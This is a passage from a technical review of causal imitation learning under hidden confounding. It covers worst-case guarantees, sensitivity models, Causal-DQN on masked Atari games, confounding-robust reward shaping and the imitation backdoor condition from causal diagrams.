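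Step 2 leaves open which reward function to use. Finding the worst transitions requires identifying the worst state, which depends on a reward function, and the demonstrations contain none. The only reward available inside the loop is −log(1 − D(s,x)), which the discriminator supplies in step 4. If the algorithm uses that reward, the state it treats as worst is the one with the lowest value according to the current discriminator, and this state can change during training.

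Ruan and colleagues call their solver for step 2 heuristic, and they don't prove that it or the training loop converges. In the two-state example, training could stop without ever reaching the worst case. Suppose the policy is a clone and the simulator begins with the nominal transitions. The occupancy measures match, so D is one half everywhere and all states have the same value. The search for the lowest-value state then ends in a tie, and keeping the nominal transitions is as good an answer as any other.

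The outcome depends on an arbitrary tie-break. If the leftover probability goes to the bad state, the imitator's expected visits there rise from 5 to 7.25. The best discriminator then gives a reward of about 1.04 in the good state and 0.52 in the bad one, because the expert now visits the good state more often than the imitator does. The bad state still has the lowest value, so the algorithm makes the same choice in the next round. If the tie-break had favoured the good state, the numbers would be reversed and the algorithm would keep to that choice instead. This happens because the adversary maximises a distance between two occupancy measures, and that distance grows in both directions from the point where they match. Robust value iteration avoids the problem because its reward function is fixed.

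Minimizing CAIL-T's objective exactly wouldn't help in this example either. The demonstrations are symmetric in the two actions and the distance is convex in the policy, so the exact minimizer is the clone, whose worst-case return is 5 − 2.25w. The policy that always takes action 1 does much better for most weights and has a guarantee up to w = 0.64, but finding it requires knowing that action 1 earns more reward, which can't be learned from states and actions alone.

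### The intensive-care experiment

Ruan and colleagues test CAIL-T on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records with readings such as heart rate and oxygen saturation, taken at varying intervals. The state summarises the patient's condition, for example whether the heart rate has been high for a long time. The action is whether to give medication. They design the reward to reflect the doctor's goals, such as keeping the patient alive. The hidden variable affects both the treatment decision and the patient's next state. Their examples are the patient's socioeconomic status and the staff's experience, which the database masks or doesn't record properly.

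CAIL-T achieves a higher expected return than both baselines, behavioural cloning and GAIL. Ruan and colleagues report that neither baseline matches the expert, and their wording suggests that CAIL-T does.

The meaning of this result depends on how Ruan and colleagues calculated the returns, which they don't explain. Nobody can go back and treat the recorded patients differently, so the returns must come from a model of what would have happened. The records don't determine that model, which is what makes this setting difficult. Ruan and colleagues call the results simulations but don't describe the simulator, the numerical reward, the discount factor or the number of patients, although their appendix gives every probability for two of the smaller experiments.

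If the simulator used the nominal transitions, an accurate clone would match the expert, so cloning's failure would suggest estimation error rather than confounding. If it used the worst-case transitions, CAIL-T had an advantage, because unlike the baselines it trains for that case. A simulator with an invented hidden variable would be a fairer test, but the outcome would then depend on how strongly that variable affected treatment and recovery. The choice of transitions would also change what GAIL learns, because it has to run its unfinished policies during training.

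The choice of reward raises a further doubt. If the reward depended only on the patient's state, as in the two-state example where the good state has a reward of 1, no policy could be guaranteed to beat the doctors. In a model where patients move to the state the doctors' patients fare worst from whenever the imposed treatment differs from the doctors' choice, imposing a treatment adds no immediate reward and leads on average to states no better than the doctors would have reached. The imitator can at best match the doctors, and only if their other choices never led to a better state than that worst one. So if CAIL-T matched the doctors in its worst case, the reward almost certainly depended on the treatment too.

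The timing of the reward also matters. If a treatment is rewarded immediately when the patient survives until the next reading, the reward depends on the next state, so the hidden variable confounds the reward as well as the transition. Basing each step's reward on the patient's condition at the start of that step avoids this, and changes the total only by a discount factor and the first reading's reward. Ruan and colleagues don't specify which timing they use.

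Finally, the experiment's hidden variables fit the model poorly. Theorem 3 assumes that U_t is drawn afresh at every step, but a patient's socioeconomic status doesn't change between two heart-rate readings, and the same staff usually stay for a whole shift. A patient's earlier treatments would then carry information about the hidden variable, and the recorded process might not be Markov. The experiment shows that CAIL-T can run on variables taken from real records and outperform two baselines in some simulation of them, but it gives no reason to expect that the learned policy would keep more patients alive.

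## When a guarantee is possible at all

Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee a policy at least as good as the expert only if the worst-case gap ν* is zero or less. Ruan and colleagues don't say which experts or rewards meet that condition, but their bounds yield most of the answer after a few lines of algebra, which are not in their paper.

### What can make up for the loss

Suppose the learner knows the nominal reward. Let V be the expert's value function, let V_min be its lowest value, and let

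N(s,x) = Σ_{s′} T̃(s,x,s′)V(s′)

be the average value of the state that follows when the expert takes x in s. Now let an imitator impose x once in state s and receive the expert's value from then on. Subtracting the worst-case backup from the expert's own Bellman equation, as in the direct proof of Theorem 1, gives the imitator's loss:

loss(s,x) = Σ_{x′≠x} P(x′|s) · d(s,x,x′)

The sum runs over the actions that the expert sometimes takes instead of x, and d depends on what is confounded.

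| Confounded | d(s,x,x′) |
|---|---|
| Rewards only | R̃(s,x′) − γ[N(s,x) − N(s,x′)] |
| Transitions only | γ[N(s,x′) − V_min] − [R̃(s,x) − R̃(s,x′)] |
| Both | R̃(s,x′) + γ[N(s,x′) − V_min] |

With confounded rewards, the imitator loses all the reward the expert earned by taking x′, and can make this up only if x leads to better states than x′ does. With confounded transitions, it may land in the worst state instead of wherever x′ would have led, and only a higher immediate reward for x can compensate. With both confounded, neither the reward term nor the transition term in the performance gap can be negative, so nothing offsets the imitator's loss.

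If every state has an action whose loss is zero or less, a policy that takes those actions is guaranteed to match the expert from any starting state. If every action has a positive loss in every state, no policy has a guarantee. In mixed cases, whether a policy has a guarantee depends on how often it visits each state.

The random instance Ruan and colleagues publish for the fully confounded case shows how much the type of confounding matters. Suppose the learner has only the instance's state and action frequencies and nominal rewards, with γ = 0.9. The expert's return is 4.06 throughout.

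| What may be confounded | Best worst-case return | Policy that attains it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.80 | Always action 1 |
| Transitions | 4.37 | Always action 1 |
| Rewards | 2.20 | Always action 0 |
| Both | 2.16 | Always action 0 |

Confounded transitions do little harm here because the two states have almost the same value for the expert. Action 1 has the higher nominal reward in both states, but the expert takes action 0 more often. If the rewards are unconfounded, the expert forgoes reward that the imitator can earn. If they are confounded, the expert may have had good reasons for choosing action 0 when it did.

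For the car that can slide into a ditch, by contrast, confounded transitions do more harm than confounded rewards. Each time the imitator steers gently on the road, it loses 0.9 from confounded transitions alone and 0.1 from confounded rewards alone.

### Experts that make good use of what they see

No imitator can be guaranteed to match an expert that is optimal given the state and the hidden variable, if that expert earns more than any policy based on the state alone. The proof needs no bounds. Every imitator uses only the state, so it falls short of the expert in the true environment. A guarantee must hold in every compatible model, and the true environment is one of them, so ν* is positive.

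The argument applies whichever component is confounded and however narrow the reward family is. Adding correct assumptions doesn't help either, because they never exclude the true model. The only way around the argument is to give the imitator more information to act on.

The same reasoning gives a necessary condition for experts that aren't optimal. Expert performance can be guaranteed only if the expert's return in the true environment is no higher than the best return possible without seeing the hidden variable. The expert must therefore fall short of the best return possible with that variable by at least as much as seeing it raises the best return.

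The shop manager easily meets this condition. The best return is 9 for someone who can tell whether the operating error is present and 8.2 for someone who sees only the stock, so the information is worth 0.8. The manager's return is 1, which is 8 below the best possible with that information. Yet the manager's records alone don't guarantee even a return of 1, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

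Bareinboim and colleagues note that ν* can fall below zero when the expert is suboptimal and the learner knows enough about the reward. In their example, the driver chooses X = 1 nine times out of ten and earns αX. A learner that knows only that α is positive can always choose 1 and beat the driver by 0.1α on average. This example has no confounding, but a negative ν* implies a suboptimal expert even with confounding. If ν* is negative, some policy based on the state alone beats the expert in the true environment, and the expert could have followed that policy.

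A guaranteed improvement therefore proves that the expert made mistakes. When only the rewards are confounded, the demonstrations can show that the expert navigated poorly, as in the instance where the expert often missed the better route back to the rewarding state. If the learner knows the reward function and only the transitions are confounded, the demonstrations can show that the expert passed up immediate reward.

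When both are confounded, demonstrations can't prove that the expert made a mistake. In the card model behind Theorem 1, the expert always follows the card and could never do better by departing from it, so any set of demonstrations is consistent with an optimal expert.

Zhang and colleagues prove that even an optimal expert is imitable if the learner can choose from the same policies as the expert.

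### How broad the reward family may be

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the nominal reward, but imitators usually don't. When rewards are confounded, even a slightly broader reward family can make a guarantee impossible.

Suppose the family contains a constant nominal reward c > 0, so that every action in every state looks equally good. The expert's return is then c/(1 − γ). In the worst case, the imitator is paid only when its action agrees with the one the expert would have taken. The chance of this is at most p_max, the largest propensity of any action in any state. Hence

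ν* ≥ c(1 − p_max)/(1 − γ)

If the expert uses more than one action in every state, p_max is below 1 and the bound is positive for every positive c. If the expert always takes the same action in some state, p_max is 1 and the bound is zero. With a constant reward, all states are equally valuable, so the imitator can't make up the loss by reaching better states. The coin example is one such case, with c = 1 and p_max = 0.5, and its bound for a single decision is 0.5, which equals the gap.

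In the instance where imitation was guaranteed with confounded rewards, ν* is about −0.18 for a known nominal reward, and p_max is 0.62. Adding even a small constant reward of 0.01 to the family of candidate rewards raises ν* to at least 0.038, which removes the guarantee.

A reward function that is only roughly constant can also make a guarantee impossible. If some reward function in the family has all its values between a and b, the expert earns at least a/(1 − γ) and the imitator is guaranteed at most p_max · b/(1 − γ), so there is no guarantee if a exceeds p_max · b. With a p_max of 0.62, one reward function with values between 0.7 and 1 is enough to prevent a guarantee. To have a guarantee, the learner must therefore be able to rule out in advance every reward function that treats all situations as roughly equally good.

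This is a problem for CAIL-R because its reward family includes constant reward functions. The penalty in its training objective does not remove them from the set over which a guarantee would have to hold.

Constant rewards are less of a problem when the transitions are confounded, since every policy earns the same under a constant reward. The difficulty comes from rewards that depend only on the state, under which the imitator can at best match the expert.

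### Limiting what the hidden variable can do

The worst cases allow the hidden variable unlimited influence. Suppose that in a single state the expert takes two actions equally often, with nominal rewards of 0.9 for action 1 and 0.1 for action 0, and that only the rewards are confounded. The expert averages 0.5. An imitator that always takes action 1 earns 0.9 on the half of the visits where the expert would have taken it too. On the other half it earns an unknown average m, so its expected reward is

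0.45 + 0.5m

If m may be 0, the imitator is guaranteed only 0.45 and can't be sure of matching the expert. If m is known to be at least 0.1, which is exactly what the expert earned on the same visits by taking action 0, the imitator is guaranteed to match the expert. The imitator therefore needs to know that, on the visits where the expert took action 0, the expert would have done no worse on average by taking action 1. If the expert is optimal given what it sees, m can't be higher than 0.1.

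Sensitivity models express limits of this kind with a single number. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use the marginal sensitivity model, which restricts how strongly the hidden variable can affect the expert's choice. The odds of an action are its probability divided by the probability of not taking it. The model requires that

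1/Γ ≤ odds of x given s and u / odds of x given s ≤ Γ

for some chosen Γ ≥ 1. Here u is the part of the hidden variable that also affects the outcome, so the expert's private coin flips don't count. With Γ = 1 there is no confounding. With Γ = 9, an expert that takes an action half the time overall must take it between 10% and 90% of the time whatever the value of u.

By Bayes' rule, the limit on choices means that any given outcome of x can be at most Γ times as frequent on the visits where the expert passed x over as on the visits where it chose x. Suppose rewards are either 0 or 1. Action 1 gave a reward of 0 on 10% of the visits where the expert took it, so it would have done so on at most 10% · Γ of the other visits. So m is at least 1 − 0.1Γ, and the guarantee holds for every Γ up to 9. If rewards can also fall between 0 and 1, with the same average, m can only be higher, so the threshold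 is no lower.

The guarantee can be much more sensitive to confounding in the transitions. In the two-state example from the case of confounded transitions, the reward gave weight w to the good state and 1 − w to the better-paid action. Without a limit on confounding, the guarantee fails once w exceeds 0.64. For w = 0.8, the guarantee holds again if Γ is at most 1.8. For w = 1, where only the state matters, it fails for every Γ above 1. Kallus and Zhou also study rewards that depend only on the observed state, but they evaluate given policies and do not try to match an expert.

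Any finite Γ, however large, assumes that if the expert ever takes an action in some state, it sometimes takes that action there under every value of u. A driver who brakes every time the tail light ahead comes on violates this assumption, and so does the expert in the coin example. The assumption also means that any possible outcome of x must sometimes occur in the demonstrations. In the car example, the demonstrations never show gentle steering ending in the ditch, so the worst-case value of always steering gently rises from 4.74 to 10 for any finite Γ, even a million.

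The model also excludes the experts for which a guarantee is impossible. An optimal expert takes only actions that are best for the current s and u. If it also takes each of its actions under every value of u, as a finite Γ requires, those actions are all equally good whatever the value of u, so knowing u doesn't help it. A finite Γ therefore assumes that the expert doesn't exploit the hidden variable perfectly. A guarantee also requires Γ to be small enough.

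### A limit that the data cannot test

The main objection to sensitivity models is that the demonstrations give no information about Γ. They are always consistent with Γ = 1, because the expert may have ignored the hidden variable, and with the card model, in which the card dictates the expert's choice and no finite Γ is large enough. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) calls the expert's true propensities "fundamentally unobserved" and leaves the choice of Γ to domain knowledge or heuristics. It adds that the resulting bounds can support important decisions only if the sensitivity model is correct.

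One common heuristic sets the limit by comparing the hidden variable with the recorded ones. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, leave out each recorded variable in turn, measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and assume that the hidden variable has an effect of similar size. They had a better basis for setting the limit with data from a job-training programme, because the programme had assigned eligibility at random and this gave them separate bounds on its effect.

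Neither method transfers easily to imitation. Leaving out speed and distance in turn would show how strongly each affects a driver's braking, but there is no reason to expect a tail light to matter about as much as either. A learner with access to a randomised experiment would already have avoided much of the problem.

The length of the task also matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises applications to sepsis treatment and to a trial with autistic children. Comparisons between policies remained conclusive for Γ above five when hidden variables affected only one decision, but the bounds stopped being informative at around 1.5 when hidden variables could affect every decision. A factor of 1.5 at each of ten decisions can compound to about 58.

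Kallus and Zhou avoid this by excluding hidden variables that past actions influence. They warn that without this restriction, the bounds might have to be "exponentially conservative". Their condition allows a hidden variable that is drawn afresh at every step, as in the confounded Markov decision process, or one that stays fixed for each individual, such as a patient's socioeconomic status.

Sensitivity analysis is useful even without a trusted value of Γ, because it can identify the value at which a conclusion changes. A driving engineer or a physician can argue about a claim such as "always taking action 1 matches the expert unless the hidden variable can shift the odds by more than a factor of nine." Ruan and colleagues mention this approach in their introduction but choose bounds with minimal assumptions. For an imitator, the threshold seems more useful, since under minimal assumptions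 there is often no policy with a guarantee.

The analysis can change a recommendation as well as weaken it. The economics survey describes a sepsis study that used a limit between 1.4 and 2.5 and the same intensive-care database as Ruan and colleagues. Its robust policy relied less on fluids and more on vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), in line with earlier clinical meta-analyses. In Jin and colleagues' second application, the preschool programme Head Start, a method that ignored hidden confounding enrolled no children, while the robust method gave priority to children from low-income families whose mothers had little education.

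### Whether the worst case is the right standard

One could object that it is overcautious to reject a policy just because it lacks a guarantee over all compatible models. In the example with nominal rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the guarantee fails only if m is below 0.1. Someone who considers every value of m between 0 and 1 equally likely would give the imitator a 90% chance of matching the expert, and would expect it to earn 0.7 per decision compared with the expert's 0.5.

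Hess et al. and Jin et al. both criticise earlier robust methods for producing overly conservative policies. They blame loose bounds and propose sharper ones. But in a confounded Markov decision process the bounds are already sharp, so the remaining pessimism comes from the worst-case standard itself. Jin et al. also point to recent work that combines worst-case criteria with quasi-Bayesian methods, which give more weight to more plausible models.

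Such weights cannot come from the demonstrations. Two people who start with different beliefs about m will still disagree after a million trajectories, because the data have the same distribution whatever the value of m. The uniform belief is also odd for an imitator. People choose an expert to imitate because they think it is competent, and a competent expert tends to avoid an action when it would turn out badly. If the expert is optimal, m is at most 0.1, and the 90% chance of matching the expert falls to almost zero.

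The cards in the worst-case model are artificial, but that is not enough to dismiss it, because they describe an expert who knows exactly when each action will work. To dismiss the model, one has to argue either that the hidden variable hardly matters or that the expert uses it poorly. Both are often true of real drivers and physicians, and evidence for either would justify a limit on confounding. Such evidence is a better reason to relax the standard than a feeling that the worst case is unlikely.

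Guarantees may also be possible if the learner aims for less than expert performance. Bareinboim and colleagues explain that the aim is usually to match an expert because the expert's performance is satisfactory, meaning it reaches some threshold. If so, a policy whose worst-case return reaches the threshold is good enough, even if it falls short of the expert. Always taking action 1 guarantees a reward of 0.45 per decision, which is 90% of the expert's. A learner can make this comparison only if it knows the nominal reward or has a narrow enough family of candidates for it.

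Another option is to make assumptions strong enough to identify the expert's policy, which removes the need for a worst-case analysis. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) does this, but acknowledges that the necessary assumptions don't hold in every application.

If the expert is still available, the learner can also replace it in only some states. Jin and colleagues suggest that when the bounds are too wide to justify assigning people to a programme, it may be better to let them choose, since they know things the policymaker doesn't. The loss expressions could be used to divide decisions in a similar way for imitation with a known nominal reward. The imitator acts in states where some action has a loss of zero or less, and the expert acts everywhere else. This is guaranteed to match the expert's performance, because neither takes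 an action with a positive loss. When both components are confounded and the demonstrations are strictly positive, the expert makes every decision.

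## What a learner can be promised when rewards are recorded

By Theorem 1, no policy is guaranteed to match the expert if a hidden variable may distort both rewards and transitions. A learner with recorded rewards can still be guaranteed a lower return. It looks for the policy whose average return is highest in the worst environment compatible with the demonstrations, and it computes that return in advance. In the random instance that illustrated Theorem 1, always taking action 0 guarantees a return of 2.16, about half the expert's 4.06.

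The computation uses the worst-case Bellman recursion, which contains the nominal reward R̃. If the demonstrations include rewards, R̃(s,x) is the average recorded reward after x in s. A pure imitator sees no rewards and knows only a family of possible reward functions. If that family includes a reward that is zero everywhere, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, and the guarantee is uninformative. Comparing the imitator with the expert avoids this problem, because the expert would earn zero too, but Theorem 1 rules out a guarantee relative to the expert.

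Besides the recorded rewards, the learner must know the lowest possible reward, a, from another source, because imposing an action may produce a lower reward than any in the records.

The records also give the expert's return, so the learner can see how far the guaranteed return falls below it. Under the conditions of Theorem 1, the guaranteed return is always lower than the expert's, so the guarantee never justifies replacing an expert who could stay. It is useful if the expert is leaving, or if the alternative is a rule whose return is already known.

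Sometimes the learner only needs to evaluate one fixed policy without deploying it. *Causal Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) studies this problem for confounded data. At each recorded step, the C-TD(λ) algorithm, from Zhang and Bareinboim's 2024 report, gives weight π(x|s) to the recorded reward and next state, and the remaining weight to the lowest reward and the worst state. An eligibility trace, a fading record of the states visited so far, lets each step also correct the values of earlier states. The trace ends when the expert takes an action that the policy would never take. The method does not require an estimate of the expert's propensities, and it converges to the worst-case value if it applies updates only at the end of each episode.

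### Causal-DQN

For large problems such as video games, Li and colleagues adapt the deep Q-network, or DQN. This neural network takes a state, such as a screen image, and outputs a value Q(s,x) for each action, an estimate of the return from taking x now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Training stores recorded steps in a memory, draws batches from it and moves the network's outputs towards targets. An ordinary DQN updates only the recorded action. Causal-DQN updates every action at every recorded step:

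- If x is the recorded action, the target is y + γ max_{x′} Q(s′,x′), as usual, where y is the recorded reward and s′ the recorded next state.
- If x is any other action, the target is a + γ min_{s″} max_{x′} Q(s″,x′), the lowest reward plus the discounted value of the worst state.

If a driver brakes on 90% of the visits to a state, the network's target for braking is the usual one on those visits and the pessimistic one on the other 10%. Training minimises squared error, so the network learns to predict the average of its targets. This average already weights the two targets by the propensities, so they don't need to be estimated separately.

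Finding the worst state exactly would require searching all possible screens, so Causal-DQN samples possible next states at random and takes the one with the lowest estimated value. If one state in a thousand is disastrous, a random sample of 500 misses all of the disastrous states 61% of the time, and the computed return is then too high to be a guarantee. Errors in the network tend to lower the computed return, because the minimum tends to select states that the network undervalues. The network's output is therefore only an estimate of the valid lower bound that the recursion gives.

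Writing w for the pessimistic target and G(s,x) for the average of the usual targets, the values settle at

Q(s,x) = w + P(x|s) · [G(s,x) − w]

Since w is the same for every state and action, the best action is the one with the largest product of propensity and advantage over the worst case. If the actions look about equally good in the records, Causal-DQN takes the expert's most common action, so it can behave much like a clone that always picks the most likely action.

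### Pong with half the screen hidden

Li and colleagues begin with Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Their demonstrator is a strong pre-trained agent that sees the whole screen. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that most affect an agent's output, shows that this agent tracks the opponent's paddle. A mask hides that paddle and the score from the learner. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better in the learner's records than they are.

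An ordinary DQN trained on these records loses by an average of 20.8 points out of a possible 21. Causal-DQN wins by 21.0, slightly more than the demonstrator's 20.8. It learns to follow the ball and place shots in the corners, where the game's built-in opponent can't return them.

The full test covers twelve Atari games. To choose the masks, Li and colleagues looked for information that the demonstrator used but a good player could do without. They compare Causal-DQN with a DQN trained on the demonstrator's play, the same network with a memory component, and a DQN that plays the masked game itself. Each method trains for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs. Six of the games show the range of results:

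| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN on demonstrations | DQN playing itself | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −9.8 | −0.6 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 131 |
| Gopher | The gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 752 | 289 | 7,327 |
| ChopperCommand | Radar map, score, lives | 1,280 | 1,076 | 1,192 | 1,658 |
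| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 282 | 237 | 980 |

Causal-DQN averages 1.04 over the twelve games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1, and no baseline exceeds 0.13. Causal-DQN beats the demonstrator in seven games. These results don't conflict with Theorem 1, because the games are not the worst environments compatible with the records.

Causal-DQN clearly learns something useful from the demonstrations, but the gain may not come from handling confounding. In Breakout the mask hides only the score and the remaining lives, which hardly affect where the paddle should go, yet the ordinary DQN scores 1.2, below the 1.7 of random play. A DQN that learns from another agent's play can also fail without confounding, because the records contain few examples of what follows the actions that agent avoids. The pessimistic target corrects this too. Training time also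 matters, since Li and colleagues note that the DQN playing for itself usually starts to improve after three million steps. The baselines omit behavioural cloning, which would be the most informative comparison because Causal-DQN favours common actions.

The games also depart from the theory in two ways. The opponent's position in Pong changes gradually from frame to frame, whereas the recursion assumes that a hidden variable is drawn anew at every step. In the detailed version of the algorithm, the program also replaces the demonstrator's action with a random one with a small probability, which gives the learner some experimental data that ordinary recordings wouldn't contain.

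With a second, stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN's average falls to 0.55, while the baselines stay near zero. Its scores rise in most games, but the demonstrator's rise more. In Boxing it loses by about 17 points because this demonstrator fights in the right half of the ring, which is masked from the learner. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. In Asterix the demonstrator scores about 250,000 and Causal-DQN 586. Li and colleagues suspect that this demonstrator varies its actions more, and that a learner restricted to one action per state performs poorly with such data.

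### How small the guarantee can become

The scores don't show how much return the method could have guaranteed beforehand, and on long tasks the answer may be very little. Suppose the expert earns 1 at every step, and there is also a state like the ditch, where every later reward is 0. The learner always takes the expert's most common action, which has propensity p in every state outside the ditch. Its worst-case return is then p/(1 − γp), while the expert earns 1/(1 − γ). The table gives the guaranteed return as a share of the expert's:

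| Propensity p | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

As γ approaches 1, the guaranteed return approaches p/(1 − p), the average number of steps before the learner first takes an action the expert wouldn't have taken. With p = 0.9, that is 9 rewards, however long the task lasts. The guarantee is this low because of the ditch; if all states had equally good prospects, the guaranteed share would be p for any horizon.

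Having many actions widens the ranges only if the expert spreads its choices over them. An expert that takes the same action 99% of the time leaves a narrow range for that action, even if a hundred others are available. Recordings of several experts can also narrow the ranges, provided the experts acted in the same environment with the same distribution of the hidden variable. If one expert brakes 90% of the time in some state and another accelerates 90% of the time, the first narrows the range for braking and the second narrows the range for accelerating.

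A policy can be good even if its guaranteed return is very low. The policy depends on how the actions rank, and the ranking can be sensible even if every value is far too pessimistic. The Atari results are evidence about the ranking, so they would be compatible with a guaranteed return close to the lowest possible.

### Letting the learner act

A learner that can act in the environment can avoid these limits. The hidden variable doesn't influence which actions the learner chooses, so the cases in which it takes x are not a selected sample, and their averages estimate R and T rather than R̃ and T̃. The learner still doesn't see U_t, so it can at most find the best policy based on the state alone.

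Learning by trial takes many steps, and some of the trials go badly. Confounded records can shorten the process through reward shaping, which adds a bonus to each reward during training:

y + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here φ is a potential, which assigns each state a number for how promising it is. If the potential is bounded and the task continues indefinitely, the bonuses over a whole trajectory cancel except for −φ(S_1). The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged even when the potential is poor, though a poor potential slows learning and a good one speeds it up.

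The ideal potential for reward shaping is the best return possible from each state, but estimates of it from confounded records can be badly wrong. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a walking robot whose best possible return is 5.5 when stable and 5.0 when unstable. Standard methods applied to a competent demonstrator's records estimate 10 for both states, so the potential would not distinguish between them. With an incompetent demonstrator's records, the estimates are −42 for stable and −23 for unstable, and shaping with those values would penalise the robot for steadying itself.

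Li and colleagues use an upper bound instead. They reverse the worst-case recursion by assuming that, on visits where the demonstrator would have acted differently, the learner gets the highest possible reward and moves to the best state. An optimistic potential encourages the learner to visit states that might be good, and the learner corrects mistakes through its own experience. Each dataset gives a valid upper bound, so the learner can take the lowest bound for each state when it has records from several demonstrators. They also prove a better limit on the reward lost during learning than the same algorithm has without shaping.

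Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extend the method to robots with continuous actions, such as the force applied to a joint. As with CAIL-R, exact propensities are then useless, because the recursion would give every state the same maximal value. They replace the propensity with a probability density from a fitted model. They also replace the best state anywhere with the best nearby state that a second model predicts the robot could have reached by acting differently. Both models learn from the confounded records, and a density is not a valid propensity, so the result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. That matters less for shaping than for a guarantee, since a wrong potential should only slow the learner down. But they list a discount of 1 for the shaping bonus and 0.99 for the learner, so the bonuses don't cancel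 exactly and states with a high potential keep a small advantage.

The experiments covered six simulated tasks, including a one-legged hopper and a robotic hand that opens a door. In each of 18 settings, the learner could not see one or more sensor readings that the policies behind the records had used. The base learner was soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control. The comparisons included the base learner without shaping, potentials from two methods that ignore confounding, and a recurrent version of the learner that remembers earlier observations.

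| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shaping with conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Shaping with T-REX, a form of inverse reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Recurrent learner | 1.93 | 0.89 |
| Causal shaping | 1.29 | 1.09 |

The scores are relative to the learner without shaping. Causal shaping had the highest score in 8 of the 18 settings, and the recurrent learner in 5. When the hopper couldn't sense its thigh angle, causal shaping raised the hopper's return from 1,450 to 2,762, compared with about 3,500 with all sensors. When it couldn't sense any of its joint angles, shaping made no difference.

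The typical gain is modest, and part of it may come from tuning. Juliani and colleagues tried four strengths of the bonus and kept the best for each task, while the unshaped learner has no bonus to tune. Results also often varied widely between runs. When the thigh sensor was removed, the standard deviations were 836 with shaping and 1,123 without, over five runs each.

In one version of a task where a simulated cheetah runs, the recurrent learner reached a return of 7,957, while every other method stayed near 2,000. Memory can only help this much if past observations carry information about the missing sensor, so this task violates the assumption that the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step. On the walking and four-legged robots, however, the recurrent learner did far worse than the learner without shaping.

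## Assumptions that make imitation possible again

No imitator can succeed in the card model because one hidden card determines both the expert's action and how well that action works, and the environment deals new cards at every step. The model can reproduce any set of demonstrations, so only an assumption can rule it out. A causal diagram can rule it out by omitting the hidden link between the expert's choice and the reward. Instrumental variables work if the hidden influence is noise that the expert doesn't exploit. History helps if the hidden variable persists long enough for the imitator to infer it. Demonstrations can test parts of these assumptions, but often not the most important part.

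### The imitation backdoor condition

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects, and a double-headed arrow between two variables that share a hidden cause. Each missing arrow represents an assumption that there is no such effect or hidden cause.

Zhang and colleagues use the diagram to decide whether an imitator can match the expert in a single decision. They delete the arrows that leave the action X, so any path that still connects X to the reward Y reflects common causes rather than the effect of the action. A set Z of recorded variables satisfies the imitation backdoor condition if the imitator knows Z before acting, the action doesn't affect Z, and conditioning on Z closes all remaining paths.

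Conditioning on a variable normally closes a path through it. The exception is a collider, a variable at which two arrowheads on the path meet. A path through a collider is already closed, and conditioning on the collider, or on anything it affects, opens the path.

If Z satisfies the condition, then P(y|z,do(x)) = P(y|z,x). An imitator that copies the expert's frequencies given Z, π(x|z) = P(x|z), therefore produces

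Σ_{z,x} P(z) · π(x|z) · P(y|z,do(x)) = Σ_{z,x} P(z) · P(x|z) · P(y|z,x) = P(y)

which is the expert's own distribution of rewards. The learner needs only P(x|z) and never has to know how the reward works.

For example, suppose a driver brakes exactly when the tail light ahead is on. The recording shows only whether the car ahead is close or far, each half the time. The light is on in 90% of the close cases and 20% of the far ones. The reward is 1 for braking when the car is close or not braking when it is far, and 0 otherwise. The only path that must be blocked runs from the action back through the light and the distance to the reward, so conditioning on the distance is enough. The driver's expected reward is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.85. A clone that brakes 90% of the time when the car is close and 20% when it is far gets the same expected reward without observing the light.

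Now suppose the reward is 1 for braking when the light is on and for not braking when it is off. This adds an arrow from the light to the reward, and the path from the action through the light to the reward contains no recorded variable. The driver earns 1 and the same clone earns 0.75. The best policy based on distance always brakes when close and never when far, but it earns only 0.85.

The demonstrations are identical in the two cases, so they can't be used to tell which diagram is correct. If someone draws the first diagram and the second is true, the clone earns a quarter less reward than the expert. Justifying the missing arrow therefore requires some knowledge of driving.

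Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary. If no set of recorded variables satisfies it, then in some model that fits the diagram, no policy can reproduce the expert's reward distribution. In a confounded Markov decision process with confounded rewards, the condition always fails because a hidden cause affects both each action and its reward, with no recorded variable in between.

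The backdoor condition is consistent with the two-state example, where an imitator was guaranteed to beat the expert despite confounded rewards. The condition concerns matching the expert exactly in every model that fits the diagram, whatever the reward. In the example, the learner only had to earn at least as much as the expert, and it knew the nominal reward and used the recorded frequencies.

### Imitability and identifiability

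An imitator can match the expert even when it is impossible to compute what its policy would earn. In the first version of the braking example, suppose the reward might also follow the opposite rule. The clone then earns either 0.85 or 0.15, so its reward is not identifiable, but it earns the same as the driver under either rule.

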